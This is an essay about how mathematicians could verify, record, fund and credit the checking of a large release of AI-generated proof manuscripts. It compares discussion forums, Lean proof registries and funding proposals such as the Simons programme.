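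arXiv holds more than two million papers, and most mathematicians already use it. It gives every paper a permanent number and keeps all versions, and even a withdrawn paper leaves a page behind. But it doesn't host comments, and its moderators check that a submission is a scholarly paper in the right subject, not that its theorems are true.

Since January 2023, arXiv has required authors to report significant use of AI tools and take full responsibility for the whole paper, however they produced it. They may not list a tool as an author. A mathematician can therefore post a proof that a model wrote, as long as he or she takes responsibility for it. The October manuscripts fit this rule badly because, although OpenAI could put an employee's name on each one, many of those employees would be vouching for proofs they did not understand.

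arXiv has been stricter where AI made papers very easy to produce. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped taking survey articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already reviewed them. That rule doesn't cover papers with new theorems.

Bloom's site is organised by problem instead of by paper, which is probably why it works. People who care about a problem return to its page, so a claimed solution, such as Barreto's for Problem 333, quickly reaches readers who know the literature. Outsiders use the site too, including the Google DeepMind team that worked through its open problems. The site's weakness is that it depends on Bloom, who decides when a problem changes from open to solved.

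Colbrook (2026), in *AIM*, started a similar list for applied mathematics on 2 October. Each entry gives a precise statement of the problem, its motivation and references, and mathematicians can post proposed proofs for others to see. The same approach would suit OpenAI's release, because the 372 result families already group the papers roughly by problem.

### Discussion and rewriting

ProofForum is the most ambitious of the new sites. Trombetti, a group theorist in Naples, describes it as a kind of GitHub for proofs, where a result slowly gains "collective mathematical confidence". Readers can report a gap, supply a correction, shorten an argument or point out that someone has already published the theorem. The people who generate a proof, verify it and make it readable would each get a different kind of credit.

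To test the idea, Trombetti posted AI-generated papers with claimed solutions to problems from the *Kourovka Notebook*, a long-running collection of open questions in group theory. He had not checked every detail, but he argues that any outcome would be useful, including the discovery of an error. This is reasonable for a few clearly labeled papers. If every group theorist did the same, ProofForum would need far more readers than it could realistically attract.

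Trombetti also wants the site to record failed attempts, so that several groups don't spend money asking models to solve the same problem. Such a record would go out of date quickly, because a newer model may solve the problem a few months later. Each entry would need to include the model's name and the date of the attempt.

MathHelm has the smaller aim of collecting comments on the 722 manuscripts in one place. Its founders noticed that useful remarks were scattered across the internet, where few people would see them. In November they opened a forum for comments on correctness, readability, originality and key ideas, where researchers can also upload notes as PDFs. The Chinese announcement, 知识分子's *六位数学家创建“数学之舵”，剖析OpenAI的722篇论文* (2026), mentioned six founders on 2 November. The English announcement, published eleven days later, lists seven committee members, chaired by Xinyi Yuan of Peking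 University.

Fan Zheng, one of the seven committee members, has direct experience of how AI papers use other people's ideas, because Zheng's earlier work with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa suggested the strategy behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

MathHelm requires commenters to use their real names, which lets readers judge their expertise and probably discourages careless accusations. It may also deter some people from commenting. The founders write that they often hesitated to speak about the manuscripts before they felt sure of their judgement, and a doctoral student would have more reason to hesitate. The forum could let its editors post a student's question anonymously.

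MathHelm forbids any organisation to train AI models on its content, which may reassure contributors after the dispute over Buckmaster's Codex sessions. The ban would be hard to enforce because anyone can read a public forum and outsiders can't inspect a company's training data.

Nellore and colleagues improve OpenAI's papers, which can be hard to understand and can have incomplete citations. They invite volunteers to help and ask for reviewers in particular subjects. A clear rewrite makes a proof much easier to check, but it can also fix a mistake without anyone noticing, as happened when the chatbot translated a faulty factorisation into Lean. Each rewrite should therefore link to the original and list the changes to the argument.

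### Registering machine-checked proofs

Palomar accepts only results that have a Lean proof. A submitter names one exact state of a GitHub repository, which must contain a challenge file, a solution and a formalization.yaml file. Tao (2026) explains in *Palomar* that comparator runs first, then a language model judges whether the description in ordinary language matches the challenge. For each result that passes, Palomar's *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics* publishes the exact statement, the libraries it uses, and the review comments.

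The model's judgement is the weaker of the two checks, since it may miss a discrepancy that a specialist would notice. An earlier project, *VibeRegistry / slopnet* (GasStationManager, 2026), proposed instead that experts sign off on each formal statement after comparing it with the literature. That is a better check, but in February the registry contained entries for only two repositories.

Palomar has grown faster. Terence Tao, who sits on its scientific advisory board, registered a proof of Sendov's conjecture as a test on 13 August, and the proof received serial number 1. Palomar lists an entry dated 4 December with serial number 89. If the numbers are consecutive, the registry gained five or six entries a week. At that rate, it would need about ten months to register the roughly 252 October theorems whose main statement Lean may have checked.

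Reservoir's template requires a submitter to be a responsible author or maintainer of the Lean proof, or to have approval from one, so OpenAI has to submit the October proofs itself or agree to let somebody else do it. The rule discourages people from registering code they know nothing about, but it also gives the laboratory some control over which of its proofs appear.

Other rules keep the statements readable. A challenge file may have at most 1,000 lines, and it may import definitions only from Lean itself or three approved libraries, including Mathlib. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups and the proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture each have thousands of lines of their own definitions, so neither could enter in that form. These limits make sense for a public registry, because few people would read so many definitions. But they exclude the statements that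 most need an outside check, until somebody adds their definitions to an approved library.

Registration leaves the code in its owner's repository. If the owner changes a file, the hash no longer matches, but the hash can't restore a deleted file. Old proofs also stop working as Lean and Mathlib change. Lean Pool, a separate archive, maintains the projects it accepts and gives priority to those already on Palomar. It takes only completed formalisations, so most of the manuscripts that need human readers can't enter either collection.

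### From deposit to a settled status

No site yet combines all these functions. If one did, and received the 62-page manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, it would assign an identifier, store the file as version 1, and mark it "unformalised, no recorded reader". It would also link the manuscript to the two other October results its proof depends on.

A number theorist reads the first half and finds that a lemma on page 20 omits a case. She posts a signed comment on version 1, and the status changes to "open objection". There is no author to reply, so the archive notifies OpenAI and lists the manuscript as needing repair. A postdoc supplies the missing case, and the archive publishes the corrected text as version 2 under the postdoc's name. The number theorist confirms that the new version resolves her objection.

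Two other specialists then read all of version 2 and find the argument valid, but neither has checked the two results it relies on. The correct status is therefore "refereed, conditional on two manuscripts". Most journals would not print such a label beside a paper, but a reader who wanted to use the theorem would need this information.

A few months later OpenAI adds a Lean proof of the first of those results, and a specialist confirms that it covers the theorem the manuscript uses. Somebody else finds a serious error in the second result, and the archive immediately attaches a warning to every paper that depends on it. The two referees' reports remain valid because they concerned only the manuscript's own argument.

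The error affects only part of the second result. A group of mathematicians proves a weaker version and has it refereed, and one of the original referees confirms that the weaker version is enough. The Hilbert manuscript can now move to "refereed, all dependencies checked". If somebody later formalises the entire argument, the status becomes "proved", with a link to its entry in Palomar.

The manuscript's status could also have been settled if a reader had refuted the theorem or found it in an old paper, or if OpenAI had withdrawn the manuscript. If no specialist ever opened the file, the archive should keep showing it as unread.

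OpenAI was able to withdraw all three manuscripts affected by the sign error at once because it knew which papers were connected. An outside archive would need that information for all 722 manuscripts and for other people's papers that build on them.

### Too few readers and too many sites

Low participation is the most obvious weakness. By early December, only about a month had passed since MathHelm's founders first announced it, so its early numbers would be a poor guide to its future. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians endorsed the September statement calling for action on AI, which gives some reason for hope. If one in twenty of them read one manuscript, there would be about 400 readings, almost one for each of the 419 manuscripts whose main results had no Lean proof in October.

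Those readers would also have to spread out. If 400 people each picked one of the 419 manuscripts at random, the chance that nobody picked a particular one would be (1 − 1/419)^400, or about 38%. Around 160 manuscripts would have no reader, while others would have three or four. In practice, people would choose famous results and leave even more unread. A public list of unread manuscripts, where a reader could claim one for a month, would prevent much of this with almost no effort. The call for reviewers by subject from Nellore and colleagues is a step toward such a list.

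Signing a statement takes a minute, while reading a proof can take days. Even a comment that confirms one lemma or supplies one missing reference can save the next reader some work, but only if that reader can find the comment.

Reported problems are harder to find when discussion is spread across many sites. MathHelm's founders wanted to gather that discussion, but they also added another site to check. Someone might point out a gap in an October manuscript there, on Tao's blog, in the rewriting project or in one of several chat groups, and a person reading the paper on OpenAI's GitHub page would not see the comment.

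The 32 mathematicians at the October summit recommended "connected, curated mathematical repositories", according to Harvard CMSA. They did not ask for a single site, and one seems unlikely because a forum and a registry of Lean proofs do different jobs. The simplest way to connect the sites would be to give each manuscript the same identifier on all of them. A program could then collect each manuscript's comments, rewrites and Lean proofs and display them together.

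Curating results takes more work than connecting them. A curator has to merge duplicate reports, notice when a new version answers an old objection, and choose which exposition a beginner should read. The summit's report recommends that a paper using a result cite whichever references would help its readers most. For a result in an AI-written manuscript, the most helpful reference may be a ten-page rewrite by somebody else, which the curator would have to keep linked to the original. The report also suggests that large collaborations list who did the investigation, validation, writing and review. An archive could store those roles with each version.

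### Floods of weak submissions

An open archive may fill up with papers nobody wants to read. Bloom had already complained of long AI-written papers that nobody had read. In *Where will all the papers go?*, Craven (2026) points out that the literature could grow quickly even without AI-written papers. Craven imagines a mathematician who writes every line of a proof herself but finishes in half the time because she uses a model to search the literature and test her lemmas. If that became typical, the number of papers could double while the number of readers stayed the same.

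DeMillo and Lipton conclude that limited human attention will inevitably fall behind the volume of AI-generated results. Their argument is strongest against a site that treats every deposit alike. A site can accept almost everything and still protect readers' time by first showing papers that someone other than the submitter has read, while keeping the rest available through search.

Left to Solve, a website that invites people to "point your agent" at one of 45,232 open problems, relies mainly on a machine check to test solutions. By 1 December, media reports were repeating its figure of 2,616 solved problems, about 6% of the list. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) objects that thousands of the accepted proofs still need a human decision, and that many have turned out to answer the wrong question. Number 10 is a blog that also promotes DeMillo and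 Lipton's paper, so it isn't a neutral source. But the failure it describes, a valid proof attached to the wrong statement, is a familiar one that can easily occur in a large collection of informally worded problems.

Palomar's requirements would keep out some of this material, since a submitter has to describe the result in ordinary language and take responsibility for the Lean proof. For unformalised papers, an archive could ask the submitter to identify the hardest step and confirm that somebody has opened every cited source. First Proof's referees found that failed AI proofs often went wrong at the hardest step or in the citations. A careless submitter could have a model fill in the form, but a false answer would give a moderator a quick reason to reject the paper. A limit on how many unread papers each submitter may have at once would be harder to get around, as long as submitters use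 their real names.

A limit like that would have stopped OpenAI from depositing all 722 manuscripts in one day. The company could have deposited the ones with Lean proofs first and added others as people read them. That would have delayed some correct results, and OpenAI could still have posted everything on GitHub. An archive would probably do better to accept a whole batch and mark it clearly as unread, because mathematicians would otherwise have to work from the company's copy.

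### Who may call a result accepted

The new sites differ in who decides. Bloom decides alone, Palomar relies on programs, and ProofForum depends on enough readers coming to agree. Counting readers is risky, because ten people who have skimmed an introduction provide less assurance than one who has checked the difficult lemma. Voting would also tend to favour famous theorems and clear writing.

The people involved overlap, too. Ravi Vakil belongs to AGMAI and to Palomar's advisory board. Bryna Kra is also on that board, and both she and Johannes Schmitt of the rewriting project helped write the Leiden Declaration. Mathematicians who volunteer for one such task tend to volunteer for the next, and there is no sign that they have misused their positions. But if they also controlled an official label of acceptance, a mathematician who disagreed with them would have few alternatives.

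An archive can avoid most of this by reporting which checks have been done instead of issuing such a label. It can state, for example, that two named specialists read version 2 in full, that Lean has checked Theorem 1.3, and that nobody has yet searched for earlier work. Others can confirm or correct each statement. Readers can then decide how much checking they need. A mathematician about to spend a year extending the theorem will need more than one who mentions it in a lecture.

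Some disputes will remain unresolved, as they do now. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported what they considered a fatal gap in Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. A journal still published the proof in 2021, and most specialists were not persuaded. A reader who saw only the journal's decision would have thought the matter was settled. An archive that listed the objection next to the publication would have shown that the proof was disputed, without having to rule on it.

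## Who pays for the checking, and who owes it

A manuscript listed as unread still needs somebody to spend days reading it, and journals usually rely on unpaid referees for this. The custom works because mathematicians who referee other people's papers know that others will referee theirs. A company that releases 722 manuscripts in a day can't easily reciprocate, so the custom gives little guidance on who should read them.

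### Four answers

In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, AGMAI holds that a laboratory which releases substantial results that nobody understands must make sure people come to understand them, and must help pay for that work. The amount should depend on how important and complex the results are. The laboratory should not direct the work. AGMAI wants existing nonprofits with established grant procedures to choose which projects get the money, rather than the laboratories or AGMAI itself.

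AGMAI also wants laboratories to do some of the work before release by having a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. A mathematician, TheHigherGeometer, had made a similar demand more bluntly in September, after OpenAI discussed having Tristan Buckmaster write up its Navier–Stokes proof. TheHigherGeometer called turning such a proof into a proper article "a monumental and thankless effort" and thought OpenAI's own employees should do it.

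The founders of MathHelm, the forum for comments on the manuscripts, write, "Mathematicians have no obligation to check AI-generated papers." They add that anyone who happens to read part of one may notice something useful to everybody, and that a comment need not judge the whole paper. Even under that principle, a mathematician who builds on an unformalised theorem should either check it or state plainly that the new result depends on it, because authors are responsible for what they publish.

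The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics wrote that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done" and called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding. Its members publicly commit not to work for AI companies and not to publish AI-generated text, according to its founding announcement (2026). A third commitment, to avoid AI in core mathematical work, is optional.

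The Association for Human Mathematics complains on its website that the industry chose mathematics to advertise its products, regardless of the consequences for the discipline. On that view, unpaid checkers are improving OpenAI's advertisement. This is partly right, since a theorem that experts have confirmed is worth more to the company than one nobody has read. But a checker who finds a fatal error doesn't help OpenAI advertise, and colleagues who might have relied on the theorem benefit whatever the checker finds.

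Others think the answers should be public even if checking them is a burden. András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, comes close to this view in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He fears for mathematicians' jobs, including his own, but thinks many critics confuse that fear with the purpose of research. He argues that the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries. In his view, mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. If that is right, a company that has solved a problem has no good reason to keep the solution to itself.

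Many of these positions are compatible. AGMAI also calls for laboratories to release significant results as soon as possible, and one can consistently hold that OpenAI should publish and pay for the checking, and that no mathematician has to volunteer. The main disagreement is with AHM, over whether mathematicians should cooperate with the company at all.

### What the release costs people who ignore it

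AGMAI's recommendations refer to the "substantial negative externalities" that laboratories inflict on mathematicians when they use results as marketing. A negative externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as the neighbours of a noisy factory. An obvious objection is that nobody has to open OpenAI's repository. If mathematicians can ignore the manuscripts, it isn't clear that OpenAI has imposed a cost it should pay for.

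The reply is right about time spent reading out of curiosity, but it is less convincing for a doctoral student whose thesis problem is among the 372. If the manuscript is correct, her theorem will no longer be new, and if it is wrong, the problem is still open but a future employer may believe it is closed. When the manuscript is unformalised, she can find out which is true only by reading the proof or waiting for somebody else to read it. A Lean proof of the theorem would at least end the uncertainty, though it would also confirm that her result is no longer new.

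Announcing a result without a written proof can also discourage others from writing one. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes doing this himself. He had left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company when he thought of what he considers his best theorem. He was too busy to write out a proof, so he announced the theorem in a remark at the bottom of the last slide of a talk and hoped some young mathematician would write one. He now thinks this was stupid, because once he had claimed the result, nobody had a reason to write it up.

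OpenAI's manuscripts contain proofs, so they leave less undone than Bessis's slide, but a proof that specialists can't follow may have a similar effect. Anyone who spends six months producing a clear argument for the same theorem will be second, and mathematicians have traditionally given most of the credit to whoever was first. Part of this problem therefore comes from how mathematicians reward each other, which OpenAI did not invent and can't change by paying for workshops.

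Authors who want nothing to do with AI also have a little extra work they can't avoid. Anyone who publishes a new idea in one of these fields now has to check whether it is in the release. This should take minutes if a search tool finds the right manuscript, and much longer if the idea is on page 80 of a badly written one.

It is harder to tell how much attention the release takes from other research. DeMillo and Lipton stress that attention is limited. If specialists spend the winter on OpenAI's manuscripts, a colleague who has never opened the repository may wait longer for a referee's report. However, OpenAI did not submit the manuscripts to journals, and the people reading them chose to, perhaps because the manuscripts interested them more than their other work. AI-assisted papers submitted to journals take up referees' time much more directly.

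The same people may also benefit. A student who learns in her first year that her problem has been solved can choose another, whereas she might have lost three years if the company had kept its solution secret. Announcing a solution while withholding the proof is the most wasteful option. OpenAI did this on 21 September, when it said it had resolved over 100 problems. Everyone working on a well-known open problem then had reason to worry that it had been solved, with no proof to check.

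The premise holds, but for fewer burdens than the critics suggest. Most of the unavoidable ones come from a company's decision to attempt other people's problems and claim the solutions. Posting the full proofs reduces these burdens, and a Lean proof reduces them further. This is a good reason to make a laboratory pay most for the manuscripts it leaves unformalised, but not a good reason to keep correct results private.

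### The Simons programme

When OpenAI released the manuscripts, it promised money for workshops and conferences. On 15 October the Simons Foundation, a private American funder of mathematics and science, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic. The programme's stated purpose is to help mathematicians navigate the rapid rise of AI in their field (Simons Foundation, 2026), which is much broader than refereeing one company's results.

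| Contributor | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 million | Apparently cash, with AI models and computing in addition |
| Anthropic | $5 million | A mixture of cash, computing and access to its Claude models |
| Simons Foundation | $5 million, by subtraction | Not specified |

The figures for the second and third rows are less certain than OpenAI's. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the announcements did not give separate amounts for Anthropic or the foundation. The figure for Anthropic comes from a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), which also says OpenAI's models and computing are on top of its $5 million. If that report and the subtraction are both right, and the foundation is giving cash, the programme has between $10 million and $15 million to spend, and the rest is credit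 for using AI.

Such credit is of some use for checking, because a referee can ask a model to explain a step or search for a counterexample, and many mathematicians can't afford the most expensive subscriptions. It would be most useful if it covered the unreleased model that wrote the manuscripts. But credit can't be used to pay salaries, and a company can value the computing it donates at list price, which may be well above what it costs to provide.

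The foundation will invite proposals and award the grants for workshops, conferences and other activities in which researchers assess AI-assisted results, exchange views and develop standards for reviewing them. This largely meets AGMAI's condition that an existing nonprofit should choose the projects. It also protects checkers who find something embarrassing, because their next grant depends on the foundation, not OpenAI. A group that comes to rely on free computing from the two companies would have less protection.

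Euronews' *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem by pledging $5 million* (2026) presented the money as a response to criticism. The criticism after 6 October can't fully explain it, because AGMAI had asked laboratories for funding a week before the release and OpenAI had already promised some by the time AHM complained. But OpenAI had been under attack since early September, so it had reasons to want better relations with mathematicians when it made the promise. The company's opponents also have to decide whether to accept the money. AHM's members have pledged not to work for AI companies, but that doesn't settle whether they may take a foundation grant that OpenAI helped to fund.

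The foundation appears to have announced no awards from the programme by early December. On 19 October, Simons Foundation's *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026) invited applications for another set of grants, due by noon on 1 December. It is unclear whether those grants come out of the $15 million. OpenAI said it would give details of its workshops and programmes later but gave no date. Judging by the public announcements, two months after the release the programme had not yet paid for any manuscript to be checked.

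### What $7,000 a manuscript would buy

OpenAI's $5 million would come to $6,954 each if divided equally among the 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawals. In a post on 18 October, theHigherGeometer (2026) estimated that this would pay for about seven days of an expert's time at consultants' rates, or roughly $1,000 a day.

At the second First Proof trial, checking a solution of at most 12 pages took about one and a half person-days, so the referees covered at most about eight pages per person-day. At that pace, a 25-page paper, the average length of the ten that OpenAI released in August, would take about three person-days. The 62-page manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem would take nearly eight person-days, and the 199 pages on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would take about 25.

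If the average manuscript takes three days to read, reading all 719 would cost about $2.2 million, or 43% of OpenAI's contribution. Reading only the 419 whose main results had no Lean proof in October would cost about $1.3 million, or a quarter of the contribution. Three days may well be too few, because the June referees had a correct human proof to refer to. But even at nine days each, the 419 readings would cost $3.8 million, which OpenAI's contribution would cover.

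That is true only if all the money goes to refereeing, which nobody has promised. Workshops must pay for travel and hotels, and many attendees will come to learn about the best-known results. The announcements also don't restrict the programme to OpenAI's October manuscripts, so some of the money may go to other AI-generated results. If a tenth of OpenAI's contribution paid for reading, each of the 719 manuscripts would get about $700, which would buy less than a day of an expert's time.

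Reaching a correct verdict is also only the first expense. An expert might need up to a week to repair one of the faulty First Proof solutions, and writing a readable account of a long proof can take months. Not every expert can do this work. Justin Solomon of MIT admitted on a podcast that he had given up on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof within the first few pages, according to 凤凰网, so paying him for a week would probably not have produced a useful report.

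Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, so a three-day reading at $1,000 a day costs three to thirty times as much. A company that pays only for the computing has little reason to hold back a doubtful manuscript. If OpenAI had been required to pay $3,000 into a checking fund for every manuscript it released without a Lean proof, it would have owed about $1.3 million in October. OpenAI could easily afford that, but the charge would give it a reason to formalise what it could and to consider whether the rest was worth an outside reader's time. The charge would fall hardest on fields where Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions, so the fund might have to charge less for those.

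### Whether checking counts towards a job

For young researchers in academic mathematics, credit often matters more than money. Suppose a postdoc spends a month checking one of the unformalised manuscripts. If the proof is correct, the theorem is still credited to "OpenAI", and if it is wrong, the manuscript is removed from the repository. Either way, she has no new theorem to put in her next job application, while a colleague who spent the month on their own research may have one or two.

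The mathematicians who met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October want departments to change this. In their Harvard CMSA report, they acknowledge that theorems have been the main measure of achievement for decades and have shaped hiring and promotion. They recommend moving away from giving most of the credit to the first proof of a result, particularly when AI tools can produce the argument with little work. They call turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics "an important contribution", and also want credit for formalisation and maintaining shared projects.

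The report recommends that departments include these contributions in their hiring and promotion criteria and consider them when admitting graduate students and postdocs. Applicants could submit explanatory videos or statements about how they communicate mathematics, and letters of recommendation should cover this kind of work. Departments might even accept research statements without future plans, presumably because those plans could be obsolete by the time of the interview.

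Another recommendation is that departments value the expertise people gain from independent proofs and substantial partial progress, even where AI-generated work overlaps with theirs. If departments did this, the student whose thesis problem OpenAI claims to have solved would lose less by finishing her own proof, and the field might get a version that people can read.

The advice helps people who explain proofs more than people who test them. The sentence about readable mathematics concerns significant results whose proofs somebody has already verified. It doesn't cover a postdoc who shows that an obscure manuscript is wrong, though her work may have saved several colleagues from building on it. She might get credit for contributing to a shared project if she had posted her objection under her own name somewhere like MathHelm, but an anonymous referee's report would be much harder to put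 on a CV. Departments could count finding and documenting a fatal error as a research contribution, which would also reward people for reading manuscripts that are likely to fail.

The 32 participants' recommendations don't bind any department, and they came when many American departments were already collecting applications for the following year. The participants also conceded that many of the changes may temporarily give faculty more work. Judging whether an exposition is insightful takes much longer than counting papers, and many of the people who could otherwise be reading the manuscripts would have to do that judging.

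Any plan that depends on volunteers also has a problem if young mathematicians expect to leave academia, because they would then have little use for a reputation as careful readers of proofs. Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts, called mathematicians' fear for their jobs understandable. The Harvard CMSA report recommends that universities and funding agencies prioritize training and funding students and early-career mathematicians.

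Paid positions might suit them better than workshops. If a postdoc costs $100,000 a year including benefits, OpenAI's $5 million would pay for 50 for a year. Each would have about eight of the 419 manuscripts and more than six weeks for each one, enough time to check the argument, repair small errors and write a short explanation. They would need senior specialists to consult, and some would get manuscripts far outside their expertise. At the end of the year they would compete for jobs with people who had spent it proving theorems, so taking one of these positions would be a risk unless departments had begun to follow the Harvard advice by then.
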